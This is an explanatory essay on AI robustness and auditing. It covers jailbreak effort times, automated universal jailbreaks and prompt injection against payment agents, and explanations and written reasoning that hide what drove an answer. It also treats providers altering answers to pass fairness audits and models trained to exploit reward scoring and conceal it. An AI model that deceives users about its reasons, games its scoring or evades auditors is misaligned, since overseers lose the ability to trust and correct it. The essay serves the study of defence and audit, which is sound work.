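The effort needed to break a model's safeguards varies between models and between types of request. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A system card that gave only the five-hour figure would be accurate but would mislead a reader worried about fraud. If a developer releases a model's parameters, users can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix the copies they have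 downloaded.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in the science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a highly capable model is also well defended.

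Automated search has made attacks more powerful. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the Institute's staff asking an unnamed model how to make a lethal mixture. The model refused, and a tester who asked only once would have recorded that result. The staff then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe.

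OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI's description could still be true, because it compares these safeguards only with the company's earlier ones, but a buyer would learn more from how long the jailbreak took to develop.

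The Institute showed that the version it tested could be broken. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterward, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how well the final version worked, so it could not confirm whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

### What a security certificate leaves out

The security certificates that Delve's customers wanted cover access controls, such as rules on who can log in, read stored data or replace a model. Someone can manipulate a model through its inputs without breaking any of those rules. KataGo's attackers made only legal moves, and an applicant who hides keywords in a CV is still submitting a CV, as the bank invited them to do. An auditor reading the access logs would see an authorised person taking a permitted action.

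The problem is more serious for AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an invoice, and the agent follows them. The company's access controls allow this because the agent has permission to read invoices and make payments. The attacker doesn't need an account.

One defence is to scan incoming text for malicious instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests such defences with a program that keeps rewording an injected instruction until the agent obeys it. If the defender retrains the scanner on those attacks, the program searches again. The most robust defences tested in the paper, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where a tool's inputs may come from. For example, a company could let its agent take account numbers only from the user's own message. A false invoice then couldn't redirect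 a payment to a new account, however the attacker worded it.

Such a restriction is also access control, but it applies to information instead of people. A certificate covering staff logins and customer records doesn't show that a company's agent has that restriction. Ordinary access controls can still help by limiting how often each account can try an attack and by making it harder to steal a model and practise attacks on it. Article 15 of the AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail.

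### What a document could record

Developers can fairly reply that no software is free of flaws. Browsers and operating systems need regular security fixes, and people sensibly continue to use them. If one successful attack meant failure, every model the Institute tested would fail, and a buyer could not distinguish a model that lasted 10 minutes from one that lasted seven hours. But a file that records only that the system passed its robustness tests hides the same difference. The file would be more useful if it recorded how hard the system is to break and how often attacks still succeed.

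That record should begin with what the testers knew and what they were allowed to do. *PIPETTE* (2026), which deals with prompt injection, separates two advantages an attacker may have: knowing how the defence works, and being able to refine an attack through repeated attempts. Testers with neither are likely to make a system look safer than it is. The record should also give the testers' hours, computing use and number of attempts.

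A success rate means little without the number of attempts that real attackers will get. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − 0.99^k

This gives about 5% for five attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A system that "resists 99% of attacks" may be safe enough if it locks people out after five attempts, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can make 500. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better than the formula predicts. The number of successful attacks is even less informative by itself. The UK AI Security Institute reports that an exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts.

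Limits on attempts also fail if attackers can practise elsewhere. Even if the bank accepted only one CV per applicant for each vacancy, a company that sells career advice could buy the same screening tool, test thousands of CVs on it and sell the best tricks to applicants. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that somebody could develop an attack on a public Go program and then use it against a private one.

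The record should also state how well the system works during an attack, because an agent that refuses every request can't be exploited but is useless. *PIPETTE* measures both the attack success rate and "utility under attack", the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. If the developer has repaired the system, the record should give results from new attacks on the repaired version, since KataGo's repairs repeatedly worked only against the old attacks.

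For the bank's tool, the file might record that two testers who knew its design spent 40 hours attacking the March version and made 20,000 attempts. Before a repair, 3% of their attempts put an unqualified applicant on the shortlist. Afterwards, new attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, and the tool ranked honest applicants as well as before. (These figures are invented.) A better attacker might succeed more often, and the figure would need updating as attack methods improve. But a reviewer could ask whether 40 hours was enough, given who stands to gain. Forty hours might be more work than one applicant would do for one job, but a company with thousands of paying clients could easily put in that much.

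## Explanations that do not match how a system decides

Suppose the bank's CV-screening tool rejects an applicant because it handles two-column CVs badly, but the explanation attached to her score is that she lacks management experience. She spends a year managing a team and applies again with the same layout, and the tool rejects her again. The recruiter had no reason to doubt the explanation, because the applicant did have little management experience when she first applied.

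The explanation was plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation reports the factors that produced the output. A reviewer who approves a system partly because its reasons look sensible assumes they are faithful.

### What the AI Act asks for

*Article 13*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's transparency duty, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and must cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight, but they have to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable".

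Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, while the transparency duty on Annex III systems starts on 2 December 2027, according to the same site's *Article 13*.

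A knowingly false explanation would probably break these rules, since it would not give the main elements of the decision. But neither article requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful. The bank could send the rejected applicant the explanation about management experience, believing that it had complied, and she couldn't check it from her case alone. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 must let people effectively challenge decisions. A plausible but wrong explanation would lead her to challenge the wrong reason.

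The right may also add little in practice. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc argues that it remains secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

### Where an explanation comes from

An interpretable model uses a rule that people can read and follow in full, such as a short list of keywords and weights. That rule is the explanation, so the two cannot differ.

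A second program can produce an explanation of an opaque model's decision afterwards by changing the inputs and checking the outputs. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call this "post-hoc rationalisation" when the second program has no more information than an outside observer would. Such an explanation may fit the cases somebody has checked but be wrong in others, which in general can only be found by further probing. They add that users may be unable to distinguish this kind of explanation from one taken from the decision process itself.

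A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, or explain its answer when asked. The same model produces both this text and the answer, but training it to write convincing reasons doesn't guarantee that those reasons led to the answer.

Researchers can instead study a model's activations, the numbers its network calculates while processing an input. Sheh and Monteath point out that nobody could understand a complete printout of these numbers. Researchers therefore have to find patterns that people can name and then show that those patterns affect the output.

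Providers of opaque systems will find it easiest to supply explanations produced after a system has made its decision. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, lists explainability techniques as a way to provide information that Article 13 requires.

### How SHAP assigns credit

The best-known of these techniques is SHAP, which takes the difference between one output and the average output and divides it among the input features. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. For a model with two features, the calculation is:

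score for feature 1 = ½ × [v(1) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(2)]

Here v is the model's average output when the features in brackets are fixed at this applicant's values and any others vary. The formula averages the effect of fixing feature 1 first and the effect of fixing it second.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through a tiny model for which this goes wrong. With invented labels, it could be a tool that scores applicants on experience and a training certificate:

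| | No certificate | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No experience | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Experience | 1 | 1 |

An applicant with both scores 1. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the averages are v(neither) = 0.75, v(experience) = 1, v(certificate) = 1.25 and v(both) = 1. The SHAP scores are:

experience: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0.125 − 0.125 = 0

certificate: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25 + 0 = 0.25

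Experience is the only feature that can change this applicant's result by itself. Without it, the score would change from 1 to 1.5, while without the certificate it would still be 1. But SHAP assigns experience a value of zero, so the bank would tell the applicant that the certificate helped and that experience made no difference.

The two scores are calculated correctly and add up to 0.25, the gap between this applicant and the average, as SHAP guarantees. Experience gets zero because it raises the expected score when the certificate is unknown and lowers it by the same amount when the certificate is known. Applicants and recruiters will often read SHAP scores as predicting what happens when one feature changes, although a defender of SHAP can fairly say it was never meant for that. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the averages with a logical test of which features guarantee the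 output.

SHAP is easier to interpret when a model simply adds up weighted features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the formula for that case:

SHAP score = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions that differ in the population used for comparison. If a tool gives applicants 2 points for each year of experience, an applicant with 7 years has a Shapley value for experience of +6 when compared with a pool that averages 4 years, but −4 when the pool averages 9. A SHAP chart in a technical file therefore means little unless the provider names and justifies the comparison population.

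Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for moderately complex models, including neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on a misleading feature. The result shows that such failures are possible, so it doesn't make every SHAP chart useless. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that running the model many times can work better once somebody has defined the question precisely.

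### Two tools that agree on every test

Suppose a bank compares two CV-screening tools. Tool A scores applicants by experience and qualifications. Tool B follows the same rule, except that it gives zero to anyone with a career gap of more than 15 years. If 1 CV in 5,000 has such a gap, a random test set of 1,000 CVs has about an 82% chance of containing none (0.9998^1,000 ≈ 0.82). In that case, both tools will give identical scores to every CV in the test.

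Their SHAP explanations can be identical too. In its usual form, SHAP runs the tool on CVs that combine one applicant's values with those of other people in the test set. If nobody in the set has a 15-year gap, none of these combinations will have one, so none will trigger the hidden rule. A reviewer could find all 1,000 explanations sensible and approve either tool, although anyone able to read tool B's rule would see the problem in seconds.

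SHAP can also make similar models look different. *VARSHAP* (2025) cites a proof that, for some types of model, two models can behave identically around a particular case and still get arbitrarily different SHAP scores there, because they behave differently on cases far from it. Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can exploit such weaknesses. But Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) found in *SHLIME* that some combinations of explanation methods detect concealed bias much better than the individual methods do.

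### Hints that models use and do not mention

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with one that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

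In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites those figures and reports a larger test of 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own earlier choice.

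These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Young obtained them by having another language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale words, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hints, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" has mentioned the hint but has not clearly admitted relying on it. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% was almost double the 2025 figure. Young suggests this is partly because his hints were more explicit.

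Chance may also have contributed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Young reduced this variation by fixing the models' random settings, but he ran each version of a question only once. Some answers he attributed to a hint might have changed without the hint.

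Users may see less than the researchers did. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing what they know. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would often not learn what influenced it.

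In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted into the model's reasoning an instruction to leave Einstein out, with either a mild justification or an extreme one about hating humans. The models usually left him out. When the researchers asked why, the models gave the extreme reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, and the mild one in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they often invented a respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

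The true admission rates may be higher. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every run with a hint, even when the model had kept the expected item. DeepSeek-R1 kept it in 44% of runs with a mild hint. If none of those runs counted as an admission, its rate among the lists that did change would be about 63% instead of the published 35%. The difference would be much smaller for the extreme hints. The experiment also supports reading a model's reasoning, because changing the reasoning changed the answer. The later explanation was much less reliable.

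### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be faithful without being complete. A network combines many influences, and any short account has to leave some out. They had small models write many explanations for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor hint reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the others. For two less obvious kinds of hint, writing more explanations made little difference.

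But a person affected by a decision usually gets only one explanation. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 explanations would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89), while 87% of people who got a single explanation would not learn of it. Calling an explanation incomplete is a milder criticism of the model, but an incomplete explanation can do the same harm if the missing factor decided the case. The distinction is more useful to an auditor, who can ask for many explanations and look for factors that appear only occasionally.

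Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether explanations are useful even if they are imperfect. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked them, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar case, both with and without its explanation. The measure is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

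If an explanation raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, it would remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

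But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered. An auditor who read only the first answer would have recorded that the model followed a neutral principle.

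*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may be justifying an answer it has already settled on, the text may accompany the real computation without describing it, or the wording may carry a hidden code. Each needs a different test, and the paper found that no leading developer publishes a full set. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of the company's newest model is a weaker basis for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that auditing needs methods beyond reading it.

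### Should high-stakes systems be interpretable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, states her position in the title of her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She points out that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful features. One of her examples is a model that uses three short rules to predict rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

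Readable rules can expose brittle logic that passes ordinary tests. In a project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care. A test on more data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor reading the rule could see that using it to send asthma patients home would be dangerous.

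An interpretable rule can still be exploited, for example by hiding keywords in white type, but the rule's owner can also see the weakness and fix it. Rudin's argument is also weaker for free text and images, where the raw features are single words or pixels. A bank could have a language model extract each applicant's years of experience and then apply a readable formula, but the extraction would still be opaque, and hidden text in the CV could manipulate it.

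Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the use of opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because it relieved pain. Plausible medical theories have often been wrong. Theory recommended suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, for example, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that drugs that did this increased deaths. London concludes that in such fields careful evidence of accuracy for a specific use matters more than an explanation.

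This is a good reason not to reject a well-tested tool merely because it is opaque, and it is also a reason not to approve one because its explanations sound sensible. But the tool has to be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. The pneumonia network did well on X-rays from its original sources but worse in Indiana, so it would not have met London's standard there. His comparison with drugs also fits accidents better than attacks, because applicants and hackers adapt to a system in a way that a headache does not adapt to aspirin. Bacteria do adapt to antibiotics, so laboratories have to keep testing for resistance. KataGo had years of excellent results before somebody searched for a way to beat it.

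### Looking inside the model

An auditor who studies a model's internals directly could in principle find a hidden rule without giving up a capable model or waiting for a test that happens to trigger the rule. The best results so far are narrower.

Létoffé and colleagues describe logical methods that can prove which features guarantee an output. In the certificate example, these methods prove that experience alone guarantees this applicant's score of 1, whatever the other feature is, but they can't show that 1 was the right score. Such proofs cover every possible input, including hostile ones, which no set of tests can do. They are practical for small models such as decision trees but become much harder as models grow, and none could cover the full behaviour of a large language model today.

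For language models, researchers have to rely on experiments. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. In outline, a researcher removes the hint from the question but gives the model the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If the model still chooses the hinted option, the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found this even for some reasoning that never mentioned the hint. An auditor who saw only that reasoning would have missed the hint, but could have been right that the reasoning affected the answer.

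Evidence from activations is harder to interpret. When Hao and colleagues' models invented reasons for leaving out Einstein, patterns that the researchers associated with flattery and deception were strongly active. That is a correlation, and the labels depend on the examples used to find the patterns. Researchers can strengthen such evidence by suppressing a pattern and checking whether the behaviour changes. Even then, they would have shown that one pattern affected the outputs they tested, not that they had found every pattern that matters. (Attempts to detect lies from activations face the same difficulty.)

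Present methods therefore can't certify that a large model has no brittle or exploitable logic, but an auditor can use them to choose what to test next. If the bank states that its tool ignores which university an applicant attended, the auditor can take 500 CVs, change only the university and run both versions. If 60 applicants move on or off the shortlist, the statement is false, however sensible the tool's explanations look. If none do, the auditor can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that similar changes would affect the outcome for less than about 0.6% of similar CVs. The auditor can record that figure in the file without knowing how the tool works inside.

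## Audits that the audited party can influence, and the access that helps

The university test works only if the bank's tool treats the auditor's 500 CVs the same way it treats other CVs. A company that knows which inputs an auditor will use can correct its answers to those inputs without changing the others. Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had done something similar in Japan.

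### Meta and the Japanese regulators

Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. According to internal Meta documents described in a Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025), staff realised that the regulators were using the searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. The company also feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would cost it revenue.

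Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often in its ad library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, aiming to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the final week of the effort they found fewer than 100 such ads, and in the last four days they found none. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, although the report doesn't establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe.

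Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads. Staff deleted them from both the platforms and the library, and he argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He also said users' reports of scams had halved in the past year. Stone said the documents in an earlier story from the same investigation gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach to fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that story.

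Stone is right that the deleted ads were really gone, for users as well as regulators, so this was not audit manipulation in the strict sense. But the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all the ads on the platforms, and the clean-up made that sample unrepresentative. In a made-up example, scammers are running 10,000 ads and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. Deleting those 1,000 cuts the total by 10% but reduces the regulators' count to zero. The fall in users' reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of keywords, but that figure is worldwide and comes from Meta.

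New keywords would have helped the regulators at first, but according to the documents, Meta later changed the library so that its systems rechecked every ad that appeared in a new search. This removes real scams, but it also means that a regulator who repeated a search to confirm a finding might see fewer scam ads because of the first search.

Taiwan's government relied less on the library. It made platforms verify all advertisers, built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and gave the public a way to report scams. Its digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%. In Meta's own tests, the immediate effect of verification was up to 29% in the places that required it. The two figures probably measure different things over different periods, and Taiwan took several steps at once, so they don't show how well verification works. But Taiwan at least had a count that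 didn't come through Meta's search tool.

Authorities have since acted on the scams themselves. In December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* announced findings about how Meta assesses and reduces the risk from scam ads. The Digital Services Act is the EU law that requires large platforms to do this. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Meta had named scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual reports, and the Commission thinks the risk stayed largely the same throughout. Meta rejects the findings, which are not final. Tuoi Tre News' *Yokohama court dismisses suit against Meta over fake ads* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a Japanese court dismissed a claim for damages over fake celebrity ads. Neither case is known to have depended on the library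 searches.

### Two changed answers

The provider of an AI system can influence an audit more easily than Meta could, because its own computers produce every answer the auditor sees. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few of those answers a provider would have to change. They measure bias by the demographic parity gap:

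gap = share of one group that gets a positive answer − share of the other group that does

This measure subtracts one rate from the other, while New York's impact ratio divides them. The auditor sets a tolerance, and the system fails if the difference exceeds it in either direction.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the auditor sends the CV-screening tool 200 men's CVs and 200 women's. The tool shortlists 60 men (30%) and 48 women (24%), so the gap is 0.06 and the tool fails. If the provider changes the answers for two of the rejected women, 50 women (25%) are on the shortlist, the gap is 0.05 and the tool passes. In general:

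changed answers needed ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

Here that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 CVs came from women, changing the answer for one woman would move the gap by 0.025, so one change would be enough.

This example is a little less alarming than it looks, because a sample of 400 CVs gives only a rough estimate of the gap. The result typically varies by about 0.04 in either direction depending on which CVs the auditor picks, so a provider this close to the threshold could easily have passed honestly. Larger gaps are harder to hide. If the true gap were 0.15, the provider would have to change at least 20 answers.

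An auditor can try to catch this by planting check queries, for which it already knows the system's real answer. It might have sent the same CV through the ordinary public service a week earlier, for instance. If the answer in the audit is different, the provider has some explaining to do. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one changed answer as:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

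The provider has changed m of the n answers, and k of the queries are checks. The term q is the chance that a check query looks ordinary to the provider. A provider that recognises a check will answer it honestly.

With two changed answers among 400, 20 checks and q = 1, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. With 20 changed answers it is about 64%, which falls to about 40% if the provider recognises half the checks. Catching small changes takes many more checks. For a 95% chance of catching two changed answers, the auditor would need to know the real answers to 311 of the 400 queries in advance, leaving only 89 to learn from the provider. The figure of 311 is an exact count, because the formula is an approximation for audits with few checks.

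The auditor also has to know what the system would have answered. Godinot and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could label the check queries, but they would supply the correct answer, which isn't always the system's. A mismatch could then be an ordinary error by the system rather than a sign of manipulation. Even answers from the public service can differ from those given in the audit without any manipulation, if the provider has updated the system in between or if its outputs are partly random.

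### Hiding the auditor's queries

Godinot and colleagues propose to hide the queries that count among many that do not. Their protocol has three steps, shown here for the CV tool:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate queries, such as 2,000 CVs.
2. The provider runs all 2,000 through its system and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest doesn't reveal them, but it exposes any later change.
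3. The auditor picks 400 CVs at random and retrieves only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a method of fetching an item from a database without letting the owner learn which item it was.

The auditor learns no more about the system than it would from an ordinary audit of 400 queries, and the provider can't tell which answers to change. The table applies this to the same tool, with a true gap of 0.06 and equal numbers of men and women. The chance of passing assumes the auditor doesn't catch the provider, and the last column assumes 20 checks that the provider can't recognise.

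| What the provider does | Changed answers | Chance of passing | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the 400 queries and lowers their gap to 0.05 | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 100% | 9.5% |
| Doesn't know the queries and changes nothing | 0 of 2,000 | about 42% | none |
| Doesn't know the queries and lowers the gap in the whole set to 0.05 | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | about 52% | 9.5% |
| Doesn't know the queries and removes the whole gap | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | about 80% | 46% |

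Hiding the queries multiplies the number of changes by five, but this alone doesn't help the auditor, because 10 in 2,000 is the same proportion as 2 in 400. It helps because the provider can no longer be certain of passing. A random 400 may look worse than the full 2,000, so a provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to push the gap well below the tolerance, and the extra changes make it easier to catch. The table also shows that a tool with no gap at all would still fail a small audit about one time in five.

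Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three real datasets, assuming the provider wanted to hide half of each gap. With 50 checks, hiding the queries raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. In a hate speech dataset whose smallest group made up about 8% of the candidates, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. These results are calculations, and no real provider tried to cheat.

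The published results may also overstate the protocol's advantage. In all seven published settings, the number of answers changed under the new protocol matches the number that would remove the whole gap, while the figure for the ordinary audit is based on removing half. This difference explains most of the improvement. A provider willing to accept a higher risk of failing the audit could change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

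The protocol assumes that a regulator can compel the provider to take part and that the candidate CVs resemble those of real applicants. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can still adjust its answers across the whole candidate set. If the vendor of the CV tool kept a second, fairer tool just for audits and ran all 2,000 CVs through it, hiding the queries would not help, and only the check queries could expose the substitution. They also describe a stronger alternative in which the provider's model processes encrypted queries, so no agreed set is needed, but this takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

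Hidden queries would have been more useful in Japan. If Meta had not known which terms people were searching for, its staff could have made the search results look clean only by removing scam ads much more widely, which is what the regulators wanted. Godinot and colleagues write that Meta monitored the regulators' own keywords, but Reuters describes a list of the terms most popular among all Japanese users of the ad library.

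### What more access adds

Check queries give the auditor something to compare with the provider's answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor can recognise a false answer without such a comparison. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, each of which makes a yes-or-no decision from five numbers in artificial data. To simulate a dishonest provider, they sometimes replaced a classifier's response to the auditor's input with its response to another input, chosen to reverse the decision but leave the classifier about equally confident. They then trained a detector, a small neural network, to separate the honest responses from the manipulated ones.

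They scored the detector by AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray study), which here is the chance that it ranks a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. When the detector saw only the query and the yes-or-no decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. This is to be expected, because "no" is a believable answer to almost any application.

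Seeing inside the classifier helped. On average, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, and the last hidden layer (the final set of intermediate numbers before the score) added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer added 0.05, probably because the numbers nearest the input still carry some information about which input it was. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even with full access a typical detector would rank such a pair wrongly about three times in ten.

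In this simulation, the internal numbers were genuine but came from the wrong input. A provider willing to send false answers might also send false internal numbers. Goyal and colleagues expect faking these numbers to be harder than reversing a decision, but they didn't test this. An auditor who runs the model on its own computers avoids the problem, provided its copy is the same model used on real applicants.

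Access mattered much less for estimating a fairness gap. In a second task, on 1,650 similar classifiers, the detector had to estimate how far the average predictions for two groups differed. With a reasonably large detector, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs are enough to estimate it, as long as the provider hasn't doctored them. An auditor may therefore need very little access to calculate the gap, but much more to know whether the outputs are real.

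Both of these tasks used tiny networks and artificial data, and real systems might behave differently. The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models received a statement and an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The detector received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and classified whether the reply was a lie. With no hidden layers and 3,000 examples, its AUROC was 0.90. With one hidden layer, its AUROC was 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01.

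These detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing there. More training data often made this worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, which would not help with a model that lies for some other reason. An auditor who reports a lie detector's score should therefore say which lies it covers. The study's charts also show the best of 64 runs, selected by test score, so an auditor with a single attempt should expect a somewhat lower score.

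### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a less defined task than lie detection, which was to find out what was wrong with a language model. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring that developers use during training, and not to admit doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective had up to three days to discover it.

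Three of the teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send queries, and it failed. Goyal and colleagues cite the game as evidence for the value of access. The evidence is encouraging, but only one team lacked this access. The successful teams also had both the parameters and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The training data included documents that described the flaws, so searching it was a fairly direct way to find them. In a commercial audit, the training data might be far larger or off limits.

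A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), complicates the result. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. Some tools for inspecting the models' internals helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent queries. Access is useful only if the auditor has tools that can use it to produce findings, and the tools for sending queries are more mature.

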